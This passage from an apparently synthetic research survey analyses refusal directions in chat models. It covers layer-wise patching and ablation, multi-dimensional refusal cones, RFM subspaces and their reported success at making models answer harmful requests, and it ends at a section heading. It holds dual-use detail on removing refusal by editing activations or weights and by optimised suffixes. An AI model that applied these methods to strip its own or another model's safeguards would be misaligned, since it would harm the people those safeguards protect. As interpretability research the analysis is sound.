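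The COSMIC table provides a more direct test of whether the selected layer is the site of refusal. If it is, the choice of layer should not depend on how the experimenter edits the activations. But in all seven models with a usable direction under both kinds of edit, the affine edit led to a layer one to eight layers later than the linear edit did. This is probably because the affine edit happens at a single layer, so later layers can compute the refusal signal again if the edit comes too early. Siu and colleagues say that they did not investigate which layers cause refusal in the output.

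A similar inference has failed for factual knowledge. Hase and colleagues (2023, cited in Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From Latents to Wires*) found that the layers where causal tracing locates a fact barely predict where editing that fact will succeed.

Patching one layer at a time tests location more directly, and Xu and colleagues did this across all 64 layers. They took a prompt made up of a question and an affirmation, such as "Yes", and replaced the activations at its last two positions with those from the plain statement. They then measured what share of the gap between the two prompts' scores for the first word of the reply this closed. Across their 13 main cases, the median was at most 3% up to layer 24, 13% at layer 33, 40% at layer 37 and 80% at layer 50. It stayed at 87 to 89% from layer 51 to layer 60.

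A difference-in-means direction separated refused from accepted prompts much earlier, with an AUROC above 0.95 from layer 31 onward. For about 20 layers, an experimenter can therefore predict refusal accurately from the activations, but replacing them at the last two token positions has only part of the effect it has in later layers.

Even this result does not show that the model makes the decision at layer 51. Patching the last layer closes 100% of the gap because those activations directly determine the first word. Patches closer to the output carry more of the finished answer, so a high value shows only that the relevant information has arrived by that layer. The low values in earlier layers may mean that the information does not exist yet, or that it is still at other token positions and attention has not yet moved it to the end of the prompt. The development results support the second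 explanation at least in part, since patching 22 positions worked in every case and patching only the last one did not.

The number of token positions that researchers need to change can also depend on whether they are trying to restore an answer or suppress it, so results from one test may not hold for the other. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B in a setting where the model refuses to give an answer that can still be read from its activations. Copying activations at a single token position from an answering run into a refusing run fully restored the answer across a broad band of late layers. Copying them the other way had a much weaker effect, and strongly suppressed the answer only when the researchers also replaced activations at earlier positions.

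## Why a direction from one layer can work at all layers

Refusal directions change from layer to layer, so a vector from layer 12 may be a poor match for the refusal direction at layer 25. Yet in many models, ablating that one vector at every layer removes nearly all refusals.

Suppose the harmful and harmless averages at layer 12 differ by 10 units along one axis. By layer 20, the network has added 17 units along a second, perpendicular axis. The difference is now (10, 17), and its cosine with the layer-12 direction is 0.51. Ablating the layer-12 direction at layer 20 removes the 10 and leaves the 17, which is 86% of the difference's original length. Why does the model stop refusing when most of the difference remains?

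### Four explanations

Later layers may keep using the old component. In the example, the 10 units are still present at layer 20, and the output might depend on them more than on the 17 units. If so, ablating the layer-12 direction only in the late layers should also suppress refusal.

Alternatively, later layers may compute the 17 perpendicular units from the 10 units along the direction. Ablation would then remove the input those layers need to write the perpendicular part. If so, ablation must begin before they read that input, and the perpendicular part of the difference should shrink even though ablation doesn't act on it directly.

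Several layers could also carry redundant copies of the refusal signal, each sufficient to cause a refusal. Ablating a direction at one layer should then fail to stop refusals, but ablating it at every layer would succeed if the copies lie close enough to that direction.

Removing a direction at every layer might reduce refusal by damaging the model generally. In a 32-layer model, the standard procedure removes the direction more than 60 times, after every attention block and every MLP. If general damage explains the effect, harmless replies should also get worse, and removing random directions should do similar damage.

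More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model.

### Giving each layer its own direction

A 2026 experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared one direction used everywhere with a separate direction for each layer. The experimenter computed a difference-in-means vector at each of the 32 layers, at the token that closes the user's turn. The harmful set contained 297 requests that the model had refused, filtered from a pool of 550, and the harmless set contained as many Alpaca instructions. A sweep of single-layer ablations picked out layer 12 as the most effective. The main test then compared three ablations on 100 JailbreakBench requests:

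| Directions ablated | Success rate | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, except at layer 12 | 98% | −0.96 |

A reply counted as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal keywords. The refusal score comes from the model's first-token probabilities. If it is the same log-odds measure that Arditi and colleagues used, −3.67 corresponds to a refusal probability of about 0.02 and −0.98 to about 0.27. The model always took its most likely next token, so it would usually answer at either probability, and the success rates can be equal even though the scores differ.

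The experimenter concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. The experimenter also concluded that layer 12's direction transfers unusually well to other layers. The claim about transfer has some support, but the case for redundancy is weak.

All three success rates are close to 100%, which limits the comparison. The experimenter read the replies that had been counted as refusals and found that they were not refusals. In one, the model had complied but used the word "illegally", which matched the keyword "illegal". With these errors corrected, the first two ablations both succeeded on every request, so the test could not show whether one was better.

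Leaving layer 12 out of the ablation also changes very little if its neighbours have similar directions. If adjacent layers' directions have a cosine of 0.9, ablating layer 11's direction removes 81% of the squared length of a vector along layer 12's direction, and the ablation at layer 13 removes most of what layer 12 adds back. Leaving out a band of layers, such as 8 to 16, would be a more demanding test.

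Even that would not be enough, because the experiment does not distinguish separate copies of the refusal signal from a single signal passed from layer to layer. If there were only a single signal, removing it at one layer would stop refusal, so removing it at 31 of the 32 layers would too. The result of the ablation that spares layer 12 is therefore what we would expect even without redundancy.

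If the model still refused after ablation at layer 12 alone, that would show layer 12 is unnecessary. The sweep that selected layer 12 seems to have been this kind of test, and the model complied with some requests it had previously refused. That result is hard to reconcile with every other layer having a copy sufficient to produce refusal.

The gap between the refusal scores is more informative, because the single direction lowered the score further than giving each layer its own direction did. If later layers wrote their own refusal signals regardless of the ablation at layer 12, per-layer directions should have worked better. In the example, layer 20 would still have a difference of (0, 17) after that ablation. Ablating the layer-12 direction again would leave all 17 units, whereas ablating layer 20's own direction, (10, 17), would leave a vector of length 8.6. The experimental result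 suggests that the component along layer 12's direction matters at other layers too, either because later layers use it directly or because they build on it.

Caution is also warranted here because the experimenter chose layer 12 for its effect on refusal but did not select the other 31 directions that way. The first-token score can be wrong too. In a separate test that added the direction to harmless prompts, a story that opened "As he rummaged through the dusty attic" scored 8.04, far into the range for refusals, probably because "As" also begins "As an AI".

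Before any intervention, keyword scoring flagged 15 of 100 replies to harmless prompts as refusals, all wrongly. It can also miss damage to the model, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a model with all its attention removed produced the same gibberish for harmful and harmless prompts. All of this evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model.

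### Combining directions from several layers

If different layers hold separate copies of the refusal signal along different directions, ablating vectors from several layers together should suppress more refusals than ablating one. But Wollschläger and colleagues report that combining difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not improve performance.

They mention this in passing, as a contrast with a larger experiment on Gemma 2 2B. There, they used gradient descent to find refusal directions that do not affect one another under ablation, a property they call representational independence. Each additional direction they ablated raised the success rate. With four or more, the rate exceeded that of the single difference-in-means vector, though the gains then tapered off. The single vector's success rate in this model was 79%, which left room for improvement, unlike in the Llama-3.1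 experiment.

Difference-in-means vectors from different layers are probably successive versions of one signal, since removing several of them adds little over removing one. This result favours the two explanations in which later layers keep the early component or build on it, and counts against separate copies along clearly different directions. However, copies along nearly the same direction would give the same result, because removing one vector would already remove them all. The result also may not hold for every model. In Llama-3.2-1B, no single vector was enough, and stacking vectors from four layers did help.

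Wollschläger and colleagues also found direct evidence that blocking one signal can weaken another in later layers. They trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector, then ablated each one and measured the other at the last token of 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. Removing a vector leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged at that layer, so later layers must have computed part of one signal from the other. This matches the case in the example where removing the 10 units also shrinks the 17.

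### Cutting at one layer

Removing the refusal direction at one layer should be enough to stop refusal if the layers form a chain, but it should have little effect if enough other layers hold copies.

In all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested, subtracting the refusal vector only at the layer it was extracted from worked about as well as ablating it at every layer. This is good evidence that later layers don't contain independent copies of it. But the residual stream carries the change forward, so the subtracted vector can keep cancelling the original component all the way to the output. The result is therefore consistent with later layers either continuing to use the original component or building on it.

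*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a narrower edit that changes one layer's weights so that its attention block and MLP can no longer write along the refusal direction. Anything earlier layers have written stays in the residual stream.

| Model | Edited layer | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 19 | 0.575 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
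| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 0.900 | 0.475 |

OLMo and Qwen show no sign of a backup copy. Llama, the model used in the 2026 per-layer experiment, kept about half of its refusals after the edit, so a backup copy is more plausible there. But the edit may also have missed a signal that earlier layers had already written.

Another test in the same paper, which patched activations between matched requests that differed in harmfulness, suggests that timing matters in Llama. Patching in the less harmful version at layers 8, 12 or 14 reduced the model's internal refusal signal by 0.11 to 0.20. At layer 16, the reduction was 0.014, indistinguishable from zero. The paper interprets this to mean that refusal is settled in Llama before layer 16, as the blocked-signal explanation would predict. Yet patching in the more harmful version at layer 16 still increased the signal by 0.142. Redundancy could also produce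 this asymmetry, because if any one of several cues is enough for refusal, removing one has no effect even though adding one does.

A signal can be distributed without being redundant. Removing a redundant copy leaves the outcome unchanged, whereas removing part of a distributed signal weakens it. In OLMo, one attention head accounts for 11.7% of the attention heads' measured contribution to the refusal signal. The top ten, all in layers 11 to 16, account for 45%, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. The signal is therefore distributed, but it is not redundant if every contribution is needed.

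How early one can block the refusal signal also depends on which layers contain the attention heads that write it. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that the eight heads writing most strongly to the refusal direction were in layers 10 to 14, just before layer 15, where the direction was extracted. This is some evidence that attention doesn't rewrite the same vector in later layers. Son and colleagues found a direction shared by knowledge-based and safety-based refusals. The heads that write most strongly to it are late in their refusal-trained Llama and Qwen models, but between 12% and 60% of the way through Gemma. A vector from the middle of the Llama or Qwen model would come before most of that writing, but removing it could still suppress refusal if the late heads read the removed signal or write along the same direction.

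### How much else does ablation disturb?

General damage cannot be the main explanation in most of the models tested, because their benchmark scores barely change. One exception is Qwen 7B, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.1 to 41.8 in Arditi and colleagues' experiment.

Some side effects of ablating a refusal direction can be avoided while still removing refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means vector lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8. Ablating a direction that Wollschläger and colleagues trained to preserve replies to harmless requests lowered it only to 51.4, with a slightly higher success rate on harmful requests (79.9% against 78.6%). So the difference-in-means vector includes components that aren't needed to control refusal.

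In Llama-3.1-8B, the disturbance can appear before refusal changes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that the one-layer edit at half strength left the refusal rate at 0.90 but lowered accuracy on a set of moral judgements by 0.083. At full strength, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.604. Random weight edits of the same size left accuracy at about 0.747, so the loss was specific to the refusal direction.

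In the same paper, ablating a direction averaged over the chain of thought stopped 88% of GPT-OSS-20B's refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports much less damage from ablating a similar direction, so the damage may depend on the prompts or on how the experimenters estimated the direction.

### Why partial strength would help

Full ablation is a crude test because later components may compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer sometimes caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this happens even when individual heads are ablated, though the compensation is imperfect and noisy. If a model still refuses after ablation, the refusal could therefore come from a backup that becomes active only when the main signal is removed, or from a component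 that was active all along.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, separated these possibilities for a different task, judging statements true or false. They paired each statement with one of opposite truth value and found the one or two neurons that carried about half the effect on the verdict. They set those neurons to a series of values between the two statements' activations. On their scale, a dose of 1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the other statement's value.

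As the main signal is weakened, a standby component should stay flat until some amount of weakening switches it on, while a component that is always active should change in proportion. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 downstream directions responded linearly and reliably, and lines fitted at three ablation strengths predicted the results at two others well. Most of these directions already worked against the verdict in the unaltered model. Weakening the main signal reduced this opposing effect, which looks like repair if only full ablation is tested.

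Setting a component to zero can also move the dose far outside its normal range. For example, if the projection is 30 for a harmful request and 20 for its harmless partner, the midpoint is 25 and zero corresponds to a dose of −5.

Something like this may explain an odd result in OLMo. Removing the refusal direction from the activations at one layer, instead of editing the weights, did not suppress refusal. Of 100 harmful requests, 33 changed from compliance to refusal and 17 changed the other way, while removing random directions changed none.

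A similar experiment could separate the explanations for refusal. At layer 12 only, subtract a fraction $k$ of the difference vector from the activations on harmful prompts:

$$x' = x - k\,r^{(12)}, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1.$$

At $k = 1$, the harmful average at that token position equals the harmless one. Then measure the difference between the averages again at layer 20, where it was (10, 17) in the example:

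| Explanation | Difference at $k = 0.5$ | Difference at $k = 1$ | Refusal at $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output uses the old component | (5, 17) | (0, 17) | Falls |
| Later layers build on it | (5, 8.5) | (0, 0) | Falls |
| A standby copy restores it | Near (10, 17) | Near (10, 17) | Persists |
| General damage | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern | Falls equally with random vectors |

These predictions are idealised, because real layers are non-linear and a model may combine several mechanisms. A copy that is always active would leave a constant remainder at every dose, while a standby copy might not respond until the loss passed some threshold. If the difference returns after a full subtraction, the information must have come from other token positions or from features of individual prompts that the averages miss. Repeating the subtraction at more positions would help distinguish between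 these two sources.

The refusal rate alone would be a poor measure for this experiment. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit at half strength affected moral judgements but not the refusal rate. The first-token log-odds would reveal smaller changes, and full replies would show whether the model was still coherent.

Khindkar and Povarova changed the wording of refusals in Gemma-2-9B-IT by applying a vector at a single layer in graded doses. At layer 20, words about danger and harm grew steadily more frequent as the dose rose from 0.5 to 2 times the vector's natural size, and the replies stayed coherent. But at layer 31, a dose of 1.5 made all of the output degenerate, so an experiment that compares layers would need to find the usable range of doses at each one.

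## Ways to count refusal dimensions at a single layer

Papers that report how many dimensions refusal has are often counting different things. The dimension of a subspace is the number of perpendicular directions it takes to reach every point in it. Real activations vary at least slightly along almost every direction, so a researcher needs a rule for which directions to include. Four rules are in use:

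- The number of principal components that reach a set share of the variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, starting with the largest. A common threshold is 80%.
- The stable rank. For a matrix $A$ whose rows are the vectors, this is $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, where each squared singular value $\sigma_i^2$ is the total squared length of the vectors along one principal direction. It equals 1 if all the vectors lie on one line and rises as they spread out. Researchers have also used it to compare models after different kinds of refusal training.
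- The dimension of the largest concept cone, which is the largest number of perpendicular basis directions for which every non-negative combination controls refusal.
- The smallest number of directions that an experimenter must ablate together to remove the behaviour.

Variance and stable rank describe how the vectors are spread. Cones and ablation describe how the model's behaviour changes when someone edits its activations.

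### One example with four answers

Suppose a residual stream has five coordinates, and the model refuses whenever coordinate 1 is at least 3. Harmless prompts all lie at zero. Four harmful prompts lie at (4, 3, 0, 0, 0), (4, −3, 0, 0, 0), (4, 0, 3, 0, 0) and (4, 0, −3, 0, 0). Coordinates 2 and 3 represent the topic, and coordinates 4 and 5 are zero for all these prompts.

| Count | Result |
|---|---|
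| Smallest ablation that stops refusal | 1 |
| Stable rank | 1.56 |
| Components for 80% of the variance | 2 |
| Largest concept cone | 3 |

Ablating coordinate 1 stops every refusal, so the ablation count is 1. The squared lengths along the first three coordinates sum to 64, 18 and 18 respectively, for a total of 100. The stable rank is therefore 100/64, or about 1.56, and it takes two components to pass 80% of the total.

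PCA normally subtracts the average vector first. Here that would remove (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) from every prompt's vector and leave only the topic. The count would still be 2, but neither component would be related to refusal.

The cone's edges can be pictured as the three edges that meet at the bottom corner of a cube balanced on that corner. They are at right angles to each other, and each leans about 55 degrees from the vertical. The vertical represents coordinate 1, and the two horizontal dimensions represent the unused coordinates 4 and 5. Ablating the direction of one edge removes a third of the refusal component and leaves 2.67, which is below the threshold. Directions between the edges are closer to the vertical, so ablating them removes more. Adding enough of any of these directions to a harmless activation also causes refusal. The model therefore has a three-dimensional cone of refusal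 directions even though its refusal depends on only one coordinate.

The number of dimensions in this cone depends on the threshold. If the edges of an $N$-dimensional cone all remove the same amount of the refusal component, each can remove at most $1/N$ of it. A seven-dimensional cone would fit if the threshold were 3.5 instead of 3 and there were six unused coordinates instead of two, although the model would still use only coordinate 1.

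### Why difference-in-means always gives one vector

Subtracting one average from another gives a single vector, however many dimensions refusal has. Researchers who report 11 refusal directions have made 11 contrasts.

The success of that one vector does not establish the number of refusal dimensions either. Suppose harmless prompts lie at (0, 0), half of the harmful prompts lie at (4, 0) and the other half at (0, 4), and a value of at least 3 in either coordinate causes refusal. The difference-in-means vector is then (2, 2). Ablating its direction turns (4, 0) into (2, −2) and (0, 4) into (−2, 2), so refusal stops in both cases. Ablation therefore gives a count of 1, even though two separate signals cause refusal.

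To look for more dimensions, researchers can keep the difference for each pair of prompts instead of averaging the differences. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They stacked 200 differences and extracted one, two, three or five directions with three methods: PCA, singular value decomposition (SVD) without subtracting the average, and clustering. Clustering with one cluster is the same as difference-in-means.

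They define steering dimensionality as the number of directions beyond which control stops improving. Adding the directions must cause refusal, ablating them must suppress it, and the replies must remain coherent. For ordinary safety refusals, this number was 1 in both models. Clustering, SVD and PCA all worked in Qwen, but PCA failed in Llama. This would happen if subtracting the average removed most of the refusal component, as it does in the example.

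Wang and colleagues also studied how models refuse harmless requests when instructed to refuse everything. Ablating even five directions had little effect in Llama and damaged the replies in Qwen. The researchers conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry than safety refusal.

That conclusion is stronger than the results support. If five directions work, the count is at most five, but if they fail, a different five might still have worked. The general-refusal directions also came from the last token of finished replies, where the model has already refused or answered, so directions from the end of the prompt might have done better. The evidence that the two kinds of refusal differ is stronger, because ablating the safety directions did little to suppress the instructed refusals.

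### Searching for a direction with gradient descent

Wollschläger and colleagues search for refusal directions by testing their effects on the model's output. They require that adding more of a direction makes refusal more likely, and that ablating it stops refusal of harmful prompts without changing replies to harmless ones. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the vector changes:

1. Start with a random vector $r$ of length 1.
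2. Run the model on a batch of harmful prompts with $r$ ablated, and on a batch of harmless prompts with $r$ added and then with $r$ ablated.
3. Compute a loss that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones.
4. Change $r$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, rescale it to length 1, and repeat until it stops improving.

The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablation}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{addition}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

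The ablation loss is low if the model gives a high probability to a target answer on harmful prompts, and the addition loss is low if it gives a high probability to a target refusal on harmless ones. The retain loss is the KL divergence between the model's outputs on harmless prompts with and without ablation. After the search, the team uses the 2024 selection procedure to choose among the vectors from the last 20 steps.

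Ablating a direction trained for Llama-3 8B with only the addition loss bypassed refusal on about 20% of harmful requests, compared with more than 80% for a wide range of mixtures of the two behavioural losses. A direction can therefore cause refusal without being one that the model needs in order to refuse.

The search depends partly on difference-in-means, because its target answers and refusals are the model's own outputs after ablating or adding the difference-in-means vector. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may limit how different the directions can be.

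### From a direction to a cone

A single search finds one direction. To find a cone, the team optimises $N$ perpendicular basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ together, so that every direction in the following set controls refusal:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\middle|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

The coefficients cannot be negative because a negative one would push against refusal. The procedure has four steps:

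1. Start with $N$ random basis vectors.
2. Sample unit vectors evenly from the cone and average their losses, using the same three-part loss as before.
3. Add the average loss of the basis vectors themselves. These are the edges of the cone and tend to fail first.
4. Change the basis vectors to lower the total, make them perpendicular and of unit length again, and repeat.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The models came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions and measured how often ablating each one stopped refusal.

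As the dimension grew, the weakest sampled directions became much less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, the drop was especially large at five dimensions. If the team's search found no basis whose vectors all controlled refusal, it kept the basis with the most effective samples, so some directions in a "five-dimensional" cone may not work well. Causing refusal was easier than removing it. In the Qwen models, nearly all directions could cause refusal, even in the larger cones.

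This decline also appears in the cube example, which has no additional refusal signals. Ablating an edge removes half of the refusal component in two dimensions, a third in three and a fifth in five. A five-dimensional cone with weak edges could therefore surround a single refusal axis.

Cones remained more effective in the larger Qwen models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream, with 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest, leaves room for more perpendicular refusal directions. But 1,536 dimensions are already more than enough for five perpendicular vectors. Width might still help less directly, for example by making it easier to ablate a direction without disturbing something else.

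The team searched at the layer already chosen for difference-in-means. They added vectors scaled to the length of the difference-in-means vector at that layer, but ablated them at every layer, so the cone's dimension depends partly on the rest of the network. The search did not cover other layers, so it cannot show how the count varies with depth.

### Counts at different depths

Measuring variance at every layer takes much less compute. Maskey and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, separately for over-refused and correctly refused prompts. The over-refused prompts required substantially more components throughout the middle layers.

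However, they ran this analysis on the activations themselves, not on differences between refused and answered prompts, so it also includes everything else that varies between the prompts. Since activations in this model's middle layers group mainly by task, some of the additional components could describe tasks or the content of the text. The number of prompts probably does not explain the gap, because there were fewer over-refusals and smaller samples tend to need fewer components.

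Maskey and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each task and measured how much of the whole set its single best direction captured. If this is a share of squared length, dividing 1 by it gives the stable rank:

| Model | Over-refusal: share captured | Implied stable rank | Harmful refusal: share captured | Implied stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 2.1 | 79.7% | 1.3 |
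| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 1.3 | 78.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 1.5 | 73.5% | 1.4 |

Only Llama shows a large difference between the two kinds of refusal. The figures for harmful refusal are close to 1 in all three models, which fits the success of single-direction ablation.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, measured a decision subspace across the layers of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the same requests under two instructions, one to comply and one to follow safety policies strictly. They ran PCA on the differences in activations between the two, pooled over five categories of request. They identified the components related to the decision by checking which ones correlated with the model's preference for the label "REFUSE" over "COMPLY".

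In the Llama models, the top two components often explained most of the variance. In Llama-3.3-70B, they explained over 60%, with little change across layers. The share was also large in the Gemma models but varied more with depth. In the Mistral models, the variance was spread across more components, at least at some depths. "Refusal has two dimensions" would therefore describe some models and layers better than others.

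Sharma and colleagues subtract the average difference before PCA. This removes any change the instructions produce in every request, which could include a large shift towards refusal. The components then describe how requests vary around that average. In the five-coordinate example, the same step removed the refusal signal entirely.

This matters for their claim that one direction is too few. At the eighth layer from the end of Gemma-2-9B, they removed one, two or three components for each category and measured the change in the model's preference between the two labels:

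| Components removed | Mean effect on the same category | Mean effect on other categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Removing more than two components does not increase the effect on the same category, but it keeps increasing the effect on other categories. The single component in this test is the direction of largest variation around the average difference, not the average difference itself, so its weak effect is little evidence about difference-in-means. Removing the two components for policy violations lowered the preference for refusal by 8.2, while removing the two for copyright raised it by 3.8. These subspaces clearly affect the decision, since random ones of the same size had effects at least 147 times smaller on average, but a direction with a lot of variance does not necessarily push towards refusal. Sharma and colleagues say that individual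 components should not be taken for mechanisms.

### Recursive Feature Machines

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, adapts a method that looks for the directions a classifier is most sensitive to, whether or not the activations vary much along them. A Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) trains a flexible classifier $f$ to separate harmful from harmless prompts at one layer. The classifier judges a new activation by its similarity to known ones, using

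$$K_M(u, v) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(u-v)^\top M (u-v)}\right),$$

where $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and $M$ is a matrix that determines how much each direction counts towards that distance. After training, the method computes the gradient of $f$ at each of the $n$ prompts, which is the direction in which the classifier's output rises fastest. It then updates the matrix:

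$$M_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

Winninger starts the matrix $M$ from a linear classifier's direction plus the main directions of variance in the activations, because $M$ would remain one-dimensional if it started from the classifier's direction alone. A direction that appears strongly in many gradients gets more weight in the next round, and each update blends the new matrix with the old one for stability. After about six rounds, the eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues give the refusal subspace.

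The method takes seconds on a laptop, compared with hours for the cone search. Winninger compared the two by removing one, three or five directions from the weights of models in the Qwen family. The first RFM direction is removed completely and the others in proportion to their eigenvalues. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered with harmful information:

| Model | Unedited | Difference-in-means | Cone: 1 / 3 / 5 directions | RFM: 1 / 3 / 5 directions |
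|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.75 / 0.96 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.72 / 0.94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.52 / 0.83 / 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.23 / 0.28 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.62 / 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.00 | 0.06 | not tested | 0.06 / 0.17 / 0.19 |

The cone and RFM methods would give different ablation counts for the same model. In Qwen3-4B, for instance, extra cone directions add almost nothing, while the RFM result is still rising at five directions.

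Winninger infers that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. The low success rates for single directions in the 8B and 14B models fit this idea, but other experiments do not. Arditi and colleagues suppressed most refusals with one direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, one direction also removed most refusals from Qwen3-8B itself, although that experiment used different prompts and counted refusals instead of harmful answers. Winninger's single directions may therefore have worked poorly because they were bad estimates. In the 14B model, even five directions left the success rate at 0.19, and the model's MMLU score also dropped.

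The comparison with cones also doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the data differed. Winninger ran the cone search on English prompts with the models' reasoning turned off. The RFM data contained closely matched pairs in four languages, and Winninger chose a multilingual mix partly because it made the activations span a larger subspace. Some of the additional RFM directions may reflect that variety. Removing up to ten random directions did not change refusal in the 8B and 14B models, so general damage is unlikely to explain the results there. In the 1.7B model, however, removing random directions raised the success rate from 0.22 to 0.45.

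The five RFM directions do not form a cone as Wollschläger and colleagues define it, because every direction in a cone must be able to cause refusal. When Winninger added the RFM directions to harmless prompts in Qwen3-8B, the first caused refusals, the second caused a few before the output turned to nonsense, the third and fourth did almost nothing, and the fifth had no effect. Winninger leaves open how the two kinds of subspace are related.

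### Separate mechanisms, or topics and styles?

A model with five refusal dimensions might have five separate mechanisms that trigger refusal, or it might have only one, with the other dimensions reflecting the topic of the request or the wording of the refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found the best evidence for separate mechanisms, a set of representationally independent directions. Their search penalised any change in how strongly the activations express one direction when another is ablated. Each new direction had to be independent of the difference-in-means vector and all earlier directions. Later directions were less effective but still did much better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together worked better than ablating one.

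This is suggestive, but the cube example shows how one mechanism could produce a similar pattern. The cube's three edges are perpendicular, so ablating one leaves the projection onto the others unchanged, and ablating a second lowers the refusal component further, from 2.67 to 1.33. Yet ablating any of the edges lowers refusal only because each has a component along coordinate 1. In the real experiment, refusal might likewise depend on a single axis that lies partly along the difference-in-means vector and partly along the independent directions. One could test this by looking for a single combination of the independent directions whose ablation works as well as removing them all, as ablating the sum of the three edges does in the example.

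If a direction is perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector, harmful and harmless prompts have the same average activation along it at that layer and token position. If ablating it still reduces refusal, the effect must come from something both kinds of prompt share, from differences between individual prompts, or from other layers and tokens. None of these explanations requires a separate detector of harmful requests.

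Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised text that, when appended to harmful requests, made the activations express the first independent direction less strongly. The model then complied 36% of the time, about as often as when they ablated the direction. Input text can therefore weaken this direction without any edit to the activations, although they had also optimised the text to produce a compliant opening. When they tried a few directions from the four-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 2B on each prompt and kept the best result, they succeeded more often than with the same number of random samples from a single direction. So different directions work for different prompts, but this would also happen if the directions differed in topic.

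*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* traces refusal directions for 11 categories to a common set of features. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. A small core of these features recurred across the categories. Many others appeared in only one or a few categories, and some of those matched a style or domain, such as terse expressions of confusion or legal disclaimers. Adding the average direction of a category's top ten features reproduced the result that distinct directions have similar effects on refusal rates.

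Joad and colleagues also rebuilt each category's refusal direction from its own top features, and the results had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original directions. They interpret this as evidence that the directions share features, but the similarities could be just as high if no two categories had a feature in common. The overlap between the feature lists is the evidence for sharing. However, an automated labelling system described some of the shared features as harm-related in one dataset and capability-related in another, so a shared feature may not have the same role in every dataset.

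Style alone cannot explain the ablation results. Removing the safety direction made refusals of harmful requests collapse, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, beyond its abilities or based on treating it as human. If those refusals differed from safety refusals only in wording, they should have collapsed too.

Khindkar and Povarova found two sets of features that each made Gemma-2-9B-IT refuse ordinary questions, but with different explanations. When they raised the features associated with harmful content to their usual level on harmful prompts, the model refused eight of 50 ordinary questions. Doing the same with the self-reference features produced seven refusals, while random features produced none in 150 attempts. When asked about learning a language, the model called it "potentially dangerous" with the harmful-content features raised,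 and explained that, as a language model, it could not personally learn one with the self-reference features raised.

The case for separate mechanisms is strongest for broadly different kinds of refusal, such as declining a dangerous request and declining an impossible one. Within safety refusal, one direction usually accounts for most of the refusal behavior, and the additional dimensions could come from topic, style or an imperfect estimate of a single direction.

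## How training shapes refusal geometry at each depth

In many chat models, one direction accounts for most refusals, even though harmful requests range from poisons to fraud. The training data may explain why. Models learn to refuse from examples that pair harmful requests with refusals, which often open with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes that this repetition pushes the activations for all harmful prompts in the same direction, which concentrates refusal in few dimensions.

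### The push from the first token

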